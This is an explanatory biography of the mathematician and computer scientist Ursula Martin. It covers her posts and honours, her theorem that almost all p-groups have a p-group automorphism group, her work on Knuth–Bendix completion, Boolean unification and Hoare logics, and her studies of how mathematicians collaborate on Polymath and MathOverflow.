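# Ursula Martin: her career and her work in group theory, computer science and the history of computing

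## Education, posts and honours

Dame Ursula Hilda Mary Martin (born 3 August 1953) is a British mathematician and computer scientist who holds emeritus chairs at Oxford and Edinburgh. On her University of Oxford web page, *Professor Dame Ursula Martin DBE FREng FRSE DSc*, she says that she began in group theory, the algebra of symmetry, and worked from the late 1980s on making computers prove theorems. In group theory she showed that almost all groups of one common kind have very restricted symmetry. In the 2010s she turned to how mathematicians produce proofs together, on a research fellowship from 2014 to 2023. Over the same years she led the first scholarly study of the mathematics of Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published an account of Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer. She was also a member of the sixteen-person working group that wrote the Leiden Declaration of June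 2026, a statement on artificial intelligence in mathematical research.

Martin's work in computing draws on formal proof and formal verification. Mathematicians leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, but a formal proof includes every step. It is written in a precise logical language, and each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so a computer can check it. Such proofs are far too long to write comfortably by hand, so people usually build them in a proof assistant, a program such as PVS or Lean that stores the definitions, fills in routine steps and rejects any step the rules do not allow. In formal verification, an engineer states in logic what a program or device must do (its specification) and then proves that it does so. For example, an engineer might prove that an autopilot never banks an aircraft beyond a certain angle. Tests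 can cover only finitely many flights, whereas a proof covers every possible flight, but only if the specification and the mathematical model of the aircraft are right.

### Cambridge, Warwick and the first posts

Martin read mathematics at Girton College, Cambridge, and graduated in 1975. According to the University of York's profile *Professor Ursula Martin*, she first encountered a computer at Cambridge, an enormous IBM 360 that users programmed with punched cards. She then took a master's degree and a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Warwick. Her doctoral thesis, *Automorphisms of Finitely Generated Nilpotent Groups*, which she wrote under Stewart Stonehewer, is dated 1978, but biographies usually give 1979 for the doctorate.

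A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, like the turns and flips that leave a square looking the same. An automorphism of a group rearranges its elements while preserving the multiplication. Nilpotent groups are close to commutative. Combining two elements in a different order may give a different result, but if one takes the element that measures this difference, compares it in the same way with a further element, and so on, the difference disappears after a fixed number of steps. Martin's later theorem concerns finite groups whose number of elements is a power of a prime. These groups are all nilpotent, so her thesis was already close to that subject.

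Martin submitted her thesis as Ursula Webb and used that name for her first publication, in 1980, and for the next several years. Library catalogues therefore list her early papers under Webb, including Webb (1981), *An independence theorem for automorphisms of torsion-free groups*, and Webb (1985), *Using graphs to investigate the automorphism groups of nilpotent groups*. By 1986 she was publishing as Ursula Martin. She is not the walker and author of the same name, according to a note on the University of Oxford's page *Prof. Ursula Martin CBE FREng FRSE DSc*.

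The 1981 paper also gives her address as Queen Mary College, London, where she held a post that most biographies omit. In *University of London Foundation Day 2017*, the speech that presented her for an honorary degree, Edmund Robinson (2017) said she became a lecturer there straight after her doctorate, in an algebra group under Ian Macdonald and Karl Gruenberg. The college also had an early computer science department. Martin recalled that year, in the University of Oxford's *Ursula Martin receives honorary degree from London*, that she had started at Queen Mary as a junior lecturer.

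Martin then spent a period at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign before taking a post at the University of Manchester. According to the University of York profile, she became increasingly interested in using computers to solve problems in algebra and logic while in Illinois and London, and arrived in Manchester as a computer scientist. Robinson credits her with helping to establish Manchester's strength in automated proof.

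### The chairs at Royal Holloway and St Andrews

In 1985 Martin moved to Royal Holloway, another college of the University of London. The college had just been through a merger and wanted a new computer science department. Robinson calls this her first real leadership position. In 1990 the college promoted her to a personal chair, a professorship created for a particular scholar. Some biographies omit this promotion, which leaves the impression that she first became a professor at St Andrews in 1992. For example, the page that Queen Mary University of London published while she was Vice-Principal there mentions Royal Holloway only as one of several earlier "academic posts".

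According to Martin, the 1990 chair made her the first female professor of computer science in the University of London and the second in the United Kingdom, after Elizabeth Hull, whom the University of Ulster had appointed in 1989. The official citation for her damehood, in the *Birthday Honours List 2025* (2025), describes her as the first in Great Britain. The two claims are consistent because the University of Ulster is in Northern Ireland, which is part of the United Kingdom but not of Great Britain.

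Martin took up the Chair of Computational Science at St Andrews on 1 September 1992. On her own page she now describes herself as the university's second female professor, after Margaret Fairlie, who became Professor of Obstetrics and Gynaecology in 1940. For years after Martin's appointment, biographies such as Wadham College's *Ursula Martin* presented her as the first in any discipline since the university's foundation in 1411. Fairlie was the first woman to hold a chair in Scotland. According to the University of St Andrews' *Margaret Fairlie*, she had run her department since 1936, but sexist attitudes and friction between Dundee and St Andrews delayed her professorship.

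There is a basis for calling Martin either the first or the second woman to hold a chair at St Andrews. Rachel Hart, Keeper of Manuscripts and Muniments at the University of St Andrews, explained in 2017 that the governing body of St Andrews had appointed Fairlie, but to a chair at University College Dundee, which was then part of the university. By 1992 Dundee had long been a separate university. Martin was therefore the first woman to hold a chair in the town of St Andrews and the second to hold one in the university. Marie Johnston became the third a month later, when she took the chair of psychology. "Second" is the safer wording because Fairlie's chair belonged to the university. The University of St Andrews' *Honorary Professor Becomes a Dame in King's Birthday Honours* (2025) uses "second", although the government's honours citation of the previous month still used "first".

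Martin stayed at St Andrews for ten years. Robinson says that she raised a small department to a leading place in national and international league tables and got it working more closely with the other Scottish departments, which later led to a formal alliance, SICSA. He gave no figures, and his speech was meant to praise her.

### Queen Mary, Oxford and Edinburgh

Martin returned to Queen Mary as Professor of Computer Science in 2003, and from 2005 to 2009 she was its Vice-Principal for Science and Engineering, a job that was mainly reorganisation. In Robinson's account, she inherited an unusually fragmented faculty, closed activities that drained its energy, and merged closely related departments into larger schools. The Royal Society's *Professor Ursula Martin CBE* also mentions major building projects, and links her work to the college's later admission to the Russell Group, an association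 of research-intensive British universities. She clearly led a large restructuring, but it is much harder to say how much of the college's later rise came from it, since neither account compares the faculty before and after.

Her next project at Queen Mary, impactQM, ran from 2009 to 2012 with funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). It aimed to move knowledge between the university and companies, focusing on people at the start of their careers. Martin's team set up simple procedures for young academics to form links with industry and for doctoral students to spend time working in a company. The project reached the final of the Times Higher Education Awards.

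By her own account, ill health interrupted Martin's career for two years and redirected her research. She then moved to Oxford in January 2014, to a post shared by the Department of Computer Science and the Mathematical Institute, and joined Wadham College two years later. In June 2018, according to her profile among Oxford's historians of science, she left the computer science department and took her fellowship to the School of Informatics at Edinburgh. She kept a position in Oxford mathematics. Wadham College describes the 2018 move as a retirement, but she retired only from her Oxford computer science chair that year and did not retire altogether until January 2023. Since then she has held honorary positions at Cambridge and St Andrews and, from 2024, a Leverhulme Trust emeritus fellowship.

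Alongside these posts, Martin did a good deal of national advisory work. She sat on the Defence Science Advisory Council, which gave the Ministry of Defence independent scientific advice, and on the computer science panels of the Research Assessment Exercise in 2001 and 2008. In that exercise, panels of academics graded the research of university departments, and the funding councils used the grades to share out research money. She later joined a panel that advised on interdisciplinary work for the exercise's successor, the Research Excellence Framework of 2021. She also took part in the Bond Review, an inquiry into how mathematical knowledge passes from universities to its users. The review drew heavily on her own research on the impact of mathematics.

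### Work for women in computing

While still new at Queen Mary, Martin also directed Women@CL, a project at the Computer Laboratory in Cambridge, on a part-time secondment from 2003 to 2005. The project supported women in computing research, first within Cambridge and then through events around the country, with backing from Microsoft Research and Intel. Robinson adds that she persuaded the research council to contribute, and in 2017 he described this as the only formal diversity funding the council had ever given. The national events were still running that year.

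From 2002 to 2005 Martin co-chaired ACM-W, the committee on women in computing of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest professional society in the field. The committee works to bring women into computing and support those already there. Martin's own page describes her as "chairing" it, but Queen Mary University of London more exactly calls her co-chair. Robinson credits her with the current women's programmes of the ACM, the British Computer Society and the London Mathematical Society. The claim about the ACM needs some qualification. Townsend (2024) writes in *Rendering History* that a group of women founded ACM-W in 1993, nine years before Martin became co-chair. Martin contributed to that book's chapter on the committee's chairs.

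She served on the London Mathematical Society's committee for women in mathematics and chaired its committee for computer science. She later joined the Royal Society's Diversity Committee.

### Honours

Martin became a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE) in the *New Year's Honours 2012*, "for services to Computer Science". Royal Holloway gave her an honorary fellowship in July 2014 for her contribution to computer science, her part in national and international policy, and her support for women in the subject, according to the college's *Ursula Martin Honorary Fellowship*.

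Most of her academic recognition came in 2017. In February the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, elected her as one of 59 new Fellows (University of Oxford, *Ursula Martin made Fellow of the Royal Society of Edinburgh*). In September the Royal Academy of Engineering admitted her as one of fifty new Fellows. It credited her with creating practical techniques for using computational logic and algebra in industry and bringing them into use there, overseeing the transformation of a large faculty, and mentoring women in engineering (University of Oxford, *Four Oxford researchers awarded Royal Academy of Engineering fellowships*). On 22 November the University of London gave her the honorary doctorate for which Robinson wrote his speech, citing her mentoring and her research on computer proof and the history of computing.

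Martin received the Suffrage Science award in 2018 from Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton. The award is a piece of jewellery that art students at Central Saint Martins designed with scientists, and each holder chooses the woman who will have it next. In Suffrage Science's *Maths and Computing 2018 nomination speeches* (2018), Hall said that nobody she knew had done more for women in science than Martin, and mentioned her work at Cambridge and the new book on Lovelace.

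In June 2025 the King made Martin a Dame Commander of the same order (DBE). The official notice, The Gazette's *Order of the British Empire* (2025), gives the grounds as "services to Science and Education"; biographies that say "computer science" repeat the wording of her CBE. The longer citation in the *Birthday Honours List 2025* opens with her mentoring of women in computer science and mathematics, followed by her research. In the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Ursula Martin named Dame in King's Birthday Honours* (2025), Martin thanked colleagues from many disciplines, in technology companies, libraries and museums.

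## Group theory and proof by computer

### The symmetries of p-groups

Martin's best-known theorem in algebra is about the symmetries of finite groups. A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element and an inverse for every element. The number of elements is called the order of the group. A p-group is a finite group whose order is a power of a prime p, so a group of order 8 is a 2-group. The 24 rotations of a cube, an example in Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), form a group that is not a p-group for any p, since 24 is 8 × 3. The symmetries of a group are called automorphisms. They can be combined and undone, so they form a group themselves, the automorphism group.

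One reason to study p-groups is that every finite group contains them. If pⁿ is the largest power of p that divides the order of a finite group, the group has a subgroup of order pⁿ, called a Sylow p-subgroup. *Automorphism Groups of Finite p-Groups* (Helleloid, 2007) therefore describes p-groups as heuristic "building blocks" of finite groups.

Martin's first paper, in 1980, was on the automorphisms of p-groups. Each element g of a group gives an automorphism that sends every x to gxg⁻¹. Wolfgang Gaschütz had proved that every p-group with more than p elements also has an automorphism that is not of this form and whose order is a power of p. The order of an automorphism is the number of times one must apply it to return every element to where it started. Helleloid writes in *A Survey on Automorphism Groups of Finite p-Groups* that Martin found a simpler proof that avoids group cohomology.

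Six years later, Martin (1986), in the five-page *Almost all p-groups have automorphism group a p-group*, announced that the whole automorphism group of almost every p-group is itself a p-group. The first published proof, of a stronger version, appeared only in 2007, in Helleloid and Martin's *The Automorphism Group of a Finite p-Group is Almost Always a p-Group*. Persi Diaconis, Geir Helleloid's doctoral supervisor at Stanford, had introduced the two to each other. In 1994, before that proof appeared, Hans-Werner Henn and Stewart Priddy used the theorem to show that almost every p-group P, in the same sense, restricts the structure of any finite group that has P as a Sylow p-subgroup. In such a group, the elements whose order is not divisible by p form a normal subgroup, and the quotient by that subgroup is isomorphic to P.

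The five groups of order 8 illustrate the theorem. An automorphism is determined by where it sends a set of generators, which are elements whose products give the whole group. One can therefore count the automorphisms by counting the possible destinations of the generators.

| Group of order 8 | Possible destinations of the generators | Automorphisms | Is the automorphism group a 2-group? |
|---|---|---|---|
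| Cyclic, C₈ | 4 elements of order 8 | 4 | Yes |
| C₄ × C₂ | 4 for the generator of order 4, then 2 for the other | 8 | Yes |
| Dihedral (symmetries of a square) | 2 for the quarter turn, 4 for a reflection | 8 | Yes |
| Quaternion | 6 for i, then 4 for j | 24 | No |
| C₂ × C₂ × C₂ | 7, then 6, then 4 | 168 | No |

The quaternion group has an automorphism of order 3, which sends i to j, j to k and k back to i, so its automorphism group is not a 2-group. The dihedral group of order 8 has the same structure as its own automorphism group. According to Helleloid, nobody knew in 2007 whether any other non-trivial finite p-group had this property.

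The table also shows a slip in the 2007 paper. An abelian 2-group, in which the order of multiplication does not matter, is a product of cyclic groups. Its automorphism group is a 2-group exactly when the factors all have different sizes, as in C₈ and C₄ × C₂. Helleloid and Martin state this condition the wrong way round in their introduction, but their proof does not use it.

For odd primes the theorem looks much less plausible. In every abelian group, sending each element to its inverse is an automorphism, and unless it moves nothing it has order 2, which is not a power of an odd prime. So no non-trivial abelian p-group qualifies when p is odd. With help from the computational group theorist Eamonn O'Brien, Helleloid and Martin counted the small groups that do qualify:

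| Order | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p³ | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| p⁴ | 9 of 14 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| p⁵ | 36 of 51 | 0 of 67 | 1 of 77 |
| p⁶ | 211 of 267 | 30 of 504 | 65 of 685 |
| p⁷ | 2,067 of 2,328 | 2,119 of 9,310 | 11,895 of 34,297 |

For p = 3, the share is zero up to order 3⁵ and rises to 23% at order 3⁷. For p = 2, it is 89% at order 2⁷. Helleloid guessed that the difference arises because p-groups often have an automorphism of order p − 1, which is just the identity when p = 2.

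### What "almost all" means

There are infinitely many p-groups, so "almost all" needs a definition. Helleloid and Martin sort the groups by d, the smallest number of elements that generate the group, and by the lower p-length, which is the number of layers in the group. The layers of a group G come from a descending series of subgroups that starts with G itself. The second is the Frattini subgroup, which is generated by all pth powers and all commutators in G. (The commutator of x and y is x⁻¹y⁻¹xy, which measures how far they are from commuting.) Each later subgroup is generated by the pth powers of elements of the previous one and their commutators with elements of G, and the series ends when only the identity is left. Each layer is one subgroup modulo the next, and is a vector space over the integers modulo p. The symmetry group of a square has two generators and two layers.

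Now take all the p-groups with exactly d generators and at most n layers. There are finitely many, so one can ask what proportion of them have an automorphism group that is a p-group. Helleloid and Martin proved that this proportion tends to 1 in three cases:

- d grows, with p and n fixed and n at least 2;
- n grows, with p and d fixed and d at least 5;
- p grows, with d and n fixed, provided that n = 2 and d ≥ 10, or n ≥ 3 and d ≥ 6, or n ≥ 10 and d ≥ 5.

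The proof starts from the top layer, the Frattini quotient, which is a vector space of dimension d. Every automorphism of the group acts on this space as an invertible d × d matrix. Philip Hall had shown in 1934 that the automorphisms that act trivially on it always form a p-group. It is therefore enough to show that, for most groups, the identity is the only matrix that arises. This does not hold for all groups, since Roger Bryant and László Kovács proved in 1978 that any finite group can occur as the group of matrices for some p-group.

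For given d, n and p there is a largest group with d generators and n layers, and every other group in the collection is a quotient of it. Most of these quotients come from dividing out a subspace of its last layer. Two subspaces give the same group exactly when some invertible d × d matrix carries one to the other, so these groups correspond to orbits of subspaces. The matrices that arise from automorphisms of a quotient are exactly those that leave its subspace in place. Helleloid and Martin therefore had to show, by counting, that for most subspaces the identity is the only matrix that does so.

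If the last layer has dimension D, it has roughly p^(D²/4) subspaces, and any matrix other than the identity fixes at most about one in p^(D/2) of them. There are fewer than p^(d²) matrices. With d = 6 generators and three layers, for example, D is 91, so fewer than p³⁶ non-identity matrices each fix at most about one subspace in p⁴⁵, and at most about one subspace in p⁹ is fixed by any of them. With only two layers, D is d(d + 1)/2 and this estimate is too weak, so the paper needs a finer one. Helleloid and Martin did not expect their bounds to be the best possible.

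### Counting by order

The most natural definition of "almost all" instead takes every p-group of order at most pⁿ and lets n grow. Helleloid and Martin left this version open, as Avinoam Mann had in a list of questions in 1999. Their theorem does not settle it because the typical group differs between the two ways of counting. A typical Frattini subgroup has dimension about d²/4 among groups with d generators and two layers, but only about d/2 among groups of a given large order.

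For each prime p, almost all groups of order pᵐ have an automorphism group that is also a p-group. This follows from *Almost all finite groups are 2-groups of class two* (Su and Xia, October 2026). Su and Xia proved that almost all groups of order pᵐ have just two layers, with about 2m/3 generators and a Frattini subgroup of dimension about m/3. Two maps determine such a group, one giving the commutators and the other the pth powers. Its automorphism group consists of a p-group together with the changes of basis that preserve both maps. They also showed that the average number of these changes of basis is 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero. The identity always preserves both maps, so in almost every case it is the only such change of basis, and the automorphism group is a p-group.

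Su and Xia also proved that almost all finite groups are 2-groups. Li and Qiao (2026) reached the same conclusion independently in *From almost tight p-group enumeration to 2-group domination among finite groups*. Counts of groups had long been evidence for this. The paper gives 49,487,367,289 groups of order 1,024 and only 11,759,892 of all smaller orders together. Both pairs developed their proofs with OpenAI's GPT-6. Combined with the argument above, the result means that almost every finite group has an automorphism group that is a 2-group. In fact, applying any automorphism of a typical finite group twice gives the identity.

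The statement fails for small groups if the exponent stays fixed and the prime grows instead. Maglione (2015), in *Automorphisms of small prime power groups*, proved that for orders up to p⁷ the share of groups that qualify stays bounded away from 1 as p increases.

### Completion: turning equations into rules

The axioms for groups are three equations, so group theory was a natural test for early theorem-proving programs. Such a program has to decide whether one equation follows from others. Blind search is impractical because the program can apply each equation in either direction, anywhere in an expression, without end. In 1970 Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published a procedure called completion, which tries to replace the equations with one-way simplification rules. Martin worked on completion and related problems from the late 1980s.

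For groups, with e for the identity, the procedure starts with these rules:

1. e·x → x
2. x⁻¹·x → e
3. (x·y)·z → x·(y·z)

It then looks for expressions that two rules can simplify in different ways. One is (x⁻¹·x)·z. Rule 2 turns it into e·z, and rule 1 turns that into z. But rule 3 turns the same expression into x⁻¹·(x·z), where the process gets stuck. The two results must be equal, so the procedure adds a new rule:

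4. x⁻¹·(x·z) → z

Rule 4 overlaps with itself in (x⁻¹)⁻¹·(x⁻¹·(x·z)). Applied to the whole expression it gives x·z, and applied to the inner part it gives (x⁻¹)⁻¹·z. This produces another rule:

5. (x⁻¹)⁻¹·z → x·z

Now consider (x⁻¹)⁻¹·x⁻¹. Rule 2 gives e, while rule 5 gives x·x⁻¹, so there is a sixth rule:

6. x·x⁻¹ → e

The procedure has now proved that x⁻¹ cancels x from the right, though for inverses the axioms include only the rule that it cancels x from the left. After more such steps it stops with ten rules, including (x·y)⁻¹ → y⁻¹·x⁻¹. To test whether an equation holds in every group, one simplifies both sides with them as far as possible and checks whether the results are identical.

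The test works only if simplification always ends. A rule such as x·y → y·x would swap the same two elements for ever. Termination also justifies checking overlaps, because if simplification always ends and the different ways of simplifying each overlap lead to a common result, every expression has exactly one simplest form. The program therefore needs an ordering of expressions in which every rule produces a smaller expression and no sequence of ever smaller expressions continues for ever.

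Comparing lengths alone cannot justify the rule (x·y)⁻¹ → y⁻¹·x⁻¹, because the right side has more symbols than the left. The Knuth–Bendix ordering gives each symbol a weight, compares total weights, and breaks ties with a ranking of the symbols. It also requires that no variable occurs more often on the right of a rule than on the left. Suppose the inverse symbol has weight a. It occurs once on the left of this rule and twice on the right, so the left side is at least as heavy as the right only if a ≥ 2a. Since weights cannot be negative, a must be 0. The two sides then have equal weight, and the ordering gives the rule the intended direction if inverse ranks above multiplication.

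A poor choice of these weights can make completion fail. Each rule puts a linear inequality on the weights, as in this example, so a computer can search for suitable ones. Jeremy Dick, John Kalmus and Martin worked on this search in *Automating the Knuth–Bendix ordering* (1990). Martin also studied termination orderings as mathematical objects, including orderings of multisets, which are collections where repeats count but sequence does not. The total weight of an expression depends only on the multiset of its symbols. On her University of Oxford page, she says that this work gave a unified framework for the many methods then in use.

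In 1992 Martin and Mike Lai published *Some experiments with a completion theorem prover*. According to Martin's page, her work in this period included the first application of computational logic in group theory, with results well beyond the standard techniques of the time. Knuth and Bendix had already run completion on the group axioms, so the claim can only be about research problems that go beyond those axioms.

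Completion may fail because it reaches an equation that it cannot turn into a rule in either direction, or it may go on producing rules for ever. No procedure can avoid this entirely, because for some finite sets of equations no algorithm can decide which others follow. Completion also deals only with equations, whereas most theorems about groups are more complicated statements. Provers now handle such theorems on a very large scale. In October 2026 Axiom released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the groups from which all finite groups are built. Teams of AI agents wrote its 43.1 million lines in the proof assistant Lean over 24 days.

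### Boolean unification

Completion finds overlaps by unification, which means finding values for the variables in two expressions that make the expressions identical. In Boolean unification, the expressions need only be equal according to the laws of logic. Martin and Tobias Nipkow published *Unification in Boolean rings* in 1988 and a survey of the subject a year later.

A Boolean ring treats logic as arithmetic. Multiplication stands for "and", addition for "one or the other but not both", 1 for true and 0 for false, so x·x = x and x + x = 0. The equation x·y = 0 means that x and y are never both true. Ordinary unification can't solve it, because no substitution turns the expression x·y into the symbol 0. But y = (1 + x)·t is a solution for any t, and every solution has this form, so y can be anything that is true only when x is false.

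The same approach works in general. An equation f(y) = 0 has a solution exactly when f(0)·f(1) = 0, and then one formula gives all the solutions:

y = f(0) + (1 + f(0) + f(1))·t

A single formula is very convenient for a theorem prover, which in many other theories has to keep track of several unrelated families of solutions, or even infinitely many. But the condition f(0)·f(1) = 0 contains two copies of the original expression, so the length can double with each variable eliminated.

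### Checking computer algebra

From 1997 Martin applied theorem provers to the software that scientists and engineers use for calculation. A computer algebra system such as Maple manipulates formulas quickly, but a formula may hold only under conditions that the system does not check. For example, the usual method for integrating 1/x² from −1 to 1 finds the antiderivative −1/x and subtracts its value at −1 from its value at 1, which gives −2. The answer cannot be negative, because 1/x² is positive, and the integral is in fact infinite. The method fails because it requires the antiderivative to be continuous over the whole interval, and −1/x is not continuous at 0.

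A proof assistant can check a condition like this, but few users of computer algebra know how to operate one. Martin's solution was to let users work in Maple as usual while Maple makes restricted calls to the proof assistant, hiding its complexity from them. She began this work on a sabbatical at the research institute SRI and continued it with NASA. *Hidden verification for computational mathematics* (2005), with Hanne Gottliebsen and Tom Kelsey, presents the idea, and a 2013 paper with Gottliebsen, Ruth Hardy and Olga Lightfoot describes applications of proofs about real numbers in PVS.

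No algorithm can always decide whether an expression that combines functions such as sine with ordinary arithmetic equals zero. A hidden prover will therefore sometimes fail to confirm a condition that is true, and the user, who never sees the proof, still has to decide what to do.

### Hoare logic for control systems

Martin's later verification work began with a problem from engineers at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government agency. Control engineers use block diagrams to represent systems such as autopilots. In these diagrams, signals pass along wires through blocks that amplify, add or integrate them. Martin and her colleagues devised a logic for reasoning about the diagrams and found that it had the same structure as a well-known logic for computer programs.

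Tony Hoare introduced the logic for programs in 1969. Its basic statement, the Hoare triple, consists of a condition, a piece of program and another condition, for example:

{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

This means that if x is at least 0 before the program adds 1 to it, then x is at least 1 afterwards. To prove it, one replaces x in the final condition with x + 1, which gives x + 1 ≥ 1, the same as x ≥ 0. Other rules build up proofs for larger programs. If one piece of program guarantees the condition that the next one requires, the two triples join into one. For a loop, one finds a condition that each pass preserves, so it still holds when the loop ends.

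Block diagrams allow similar reasoning. If an amplifier doubles its input and the input stays between −1 and 1, the output stays between −2 and 2, and reasoning about the next block can start from that range. Programs and diagrams also fit together in similar ways. One part can follow another, and the output of a part can return to its input, through a loop to an earlier instruction in a program or a feedback wire in a control system.

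Traced monoidal categories describe mathematically anything that can be connected in sequence, in parallel and with feedback. Martin, Rob Arthan, Erik Mathiesen and Paulo Oliva used them in *A general framework for sound and complete Floyd–Hoare logics* (2009). "Sound" means that the rules prove only true statements, and "complete" means that they can prove all the true ones. According to Martin's University of Oxford page, Hoare's logic and the new logic for block diagrams are both special cases of this general framework. A designer of a new kind of system can therefore start from the general rules instead of inventing and justifying a logic from scratch.

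Arthan, Martin and Oliva returned to control engineering in *A Hoare Logic for linear systems* (2013). In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output. Real amplifiers do this only up to a certain input, after which the output stops growing, so a proof about the linear model applies to the device only while its input stays below that level.

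## How mathematicians work together

From 2014 to 2023 Martin held an EPSRC fellowship called "The social machine of mathematics". Her earlier work on computer proof dealt with arguments that were complete or nearly so. During the fellowship she studied the stage before that, when mathematicians trade guesses, examples and mistakes and use computers along the way. The project drew on philosophy, history, ethnography (close observation of how people behave) and computer science, according to the University of Edinburgh's project outline, *MathSoMac*. It grew out of studies Martin had begun at Queen Mary with Alison Pease, who works on computer models of mathematical reasoning.

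### Social machines and the "back" of mathematics

A social machine is a combination of people and computers regarded as a single problem-solving system. The idea comes from Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. In 1999 he imagined people doing the creative work on the Web and computers doing the administration.

In *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, Martin and Pease (2013) gave the Online Encyclopaedia of Integer Sequences as an example. If a user types 3, 1, 4, 1, the site returns the digits of π and 556 other possibilities, with links to the literature. Software does the matching, while people propose the sequences, discuss them on a wiki, edit the entries and run the trust that looks after the site.

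Social machines also leave records, which matter because mathematicians usually publish only the finished argument. The mathematician Reuben Hersh called published work the "front" of mathematics and the informal talk behind it the "back". Most of that talk takes place in offices and at blackboards and goes unrecorded, but two websites preserved some of it. On MathOverflow, which had 23,000 users and 40,000 conversations by 2013, research mathematicians ask and answer each other's technical questions. Polymath began in 2009, when Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve an open problem together. He and Terence Tao invited anyone to contribute, under rules that allowed tentative and even incorrect ideas and encouraged people to post each small advance at once. Gowers thought the first project might be the first full record of how anyone had solved a serious research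 problem, including the dead ends.

### Seventy-four minutes of mathematics

Martin and Pease began with a smaller version, Mini-Polymath. Each year from 2009 to 2012, Tao posted a hard problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and invited readers to solve it together. Under the rules, people who already knew the answer were asked to stay out, and the rest were told not to search for it.

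The 2011 problem concerns a finite set of points in the plane, with no three on a straight line. A line through one point turns clockwise until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on for ever. The task is to show that some choice of starting point and line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution starts with a line that has the same number of points on each side, or as close to that as possible. These numbers stay the same whenever the pivot changes. After half a turn the line is in the middle again, but its left and right sides have swapped, so it must have passed through every point on the way.

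Pease and Martin (2012), in *Seventy four minutes of mathematics*, studied how the participants found their proof. They assigned each of 174 comments, from 27 people, to the activity that it mainly served:

| Main activity | Share of comments | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 33% | Particular sets of points, including possible counterexamples |
| Conjectures | 20% | Guesses about which starting lines work |
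| Proof | 14% | Strategies such as induction |
| Concepts | 10% | New definitions to describe the motion |
| Other | 23% | Clarifications, cross-references, thanks and smiley faces |

Only about one comment in seven was mainly about the proof itself. But these shares describe the whole conversation, much of which took place after the 74 minutes were over. In *Explanation in mathematical conversations*, Pease, Aberdein and Martin (2019) later counted 151 comments on the same research thread, from between 43 and 56 people. Only 70 of the comments came before the solution.

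One exchange from this thread shows how the coding worked. Early on, an anonymous participant pointed out that the problem is easy if the points form a convex polygon, and another asked about adding a single point inside. Jerzy, another participant, then proposed an equilateral triangle with a fourth point at its centre, arguing that the line would go round the corners for ever and never return to the centre, which would make the statement false. Joe replied that the line would alternate between the centre and the corners. (In fact, a line that starts at the centre visits two corners between visits to it.) Fourteen minutes after proposing the triangle, Jerzy wrote "I misunderstood the problem", having pictured a half-line extending from the pivot in only one direction. Dan Hagon then confirmed that the line was infinite in both directions.

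Under the 2012 scheme, the opening remark about polygons counts as an example. Martin and Pease also matched the dispute over the triangle to a pattern that the philosopher Imre Lakatos had called "monster-adjusting", in which people rescue a conjecture by reinterpreting an apparent counterexample. Lakatos illustrated it with Euler's formula for polyhedra, which says that vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2. Kepler's star polyhedron gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if its faces are five-pointed stars, but 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 if they are triangles. Similarly, the triangle with a centre stopped being a counterexample once everyone meant the same thing by "line". Martin and Pease suspected that the word "windmill" in the problem had caused the confusion, because a windmill's sail extends from the tower in one direction, but they did not test this hypothesis.

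The 2019 paper classed the last two comments as a "deep" explanation, one that starts from what a particular person has failed to understand. That classification is debatable, because Jerzy had already found the mistake when Hagon replied.

Examples were so common that Pease and Martin looked at them more closely in *Automating "human-like" example-use in mathematics* (2018). In the windmill thread, 83% of the comments about examples concerned counterexamples or cases whose status was still unclear. They then analysed in finer detail 160 comments from the first Mini-Polymath, whose problem was to order a grasshopper's jumps so that it avoids certain points. Pease, who did most of the coding and discussed it with Martin, started without fixed categories and ended up with 98 codes, which she applied 646 times. Participants often introduced hypothetical cases to explore a conjecture, and used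 counterexamples to explain things, ask questions and develop the proof. At the time, some programs could use examples to invent conjectures or repair false ones, but Pease and Martin knew of little or no software that used them to understand a conjecture or judge whether it was plausible, and they planned to build some.

### Questions on MathOverflow

Polymath participants worked on one problem together, whereas people come to MathOverflow with questions that they hope somebody else can already answer. Martin and Pease (2013), in *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, examined 100 questions about group theory, Martin's own field, from July 2010 and April 2011. They adapted an existing classification of questions on general sites and added types as the sample required:

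| Type of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Is this statement true, or when is it true? | 36% |
| What is known about this object or phenomenon? | 28% |
| Is there an example with these properties? | 14% |
| Is there a formula or a method of calculation? | 5% |
| Is there a different proof? | 5% |
| Where is this in the literature? | 4% |
| Why do I find this puzzling or contradictory? | 3% |
| What is the motivation or background? | 3% |
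| Other, such as duplicates that moderators closed | 2% |

Of the 100 questions, 78 received a reasonable answer and another 12 a partial or helpful one. Responses cited the literature in 56% of cases and gave explicit examples of groups in 34%. Often an expert could see that the cited paper implied the answer without stating it. Martin and Pease therefore pictured each user as holding a stock of facts and short inferences, which a conversation could combine into something no user had known alone. They saw few new concepts or definitions and little serious disagreement.

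In 37% of the discussions, somebody acknowledged and corrected an error. In one case, the group theorist Derek Holt constructed long chains of subgroups using powers of an odd prime. Another user asked why the prime had to be odd, and Holt agreed that it did not. The figure excludes conjectures that a response refuted and errors that nobody discussed. Martin and Pease said they had no idea how many undiscussed errors there were.

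The 90% success rate does not show how often mathematicians in general can answer each other's questions, because the site's rules favour precise questions with clear answers, and the authors thought that users had learned to choose suitable ones. The hundred questions also came from one field, so they do not show whether geometers or statisticians behave the same way.

### Testing philosophers on explanation

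Philosophers have long disagreed about what it means to explain something in mathematics, and usually argue from a few chosen proofs. Pease, Martin and the philosopher Andrew Aberdein instead tested these philosophers' claims on all four Mini-Polymath threads, which contain 742 comments and nearly 59,000 words. According to the University of Edinburgh page, the study assessed nine hypotheses, but the paper has six.

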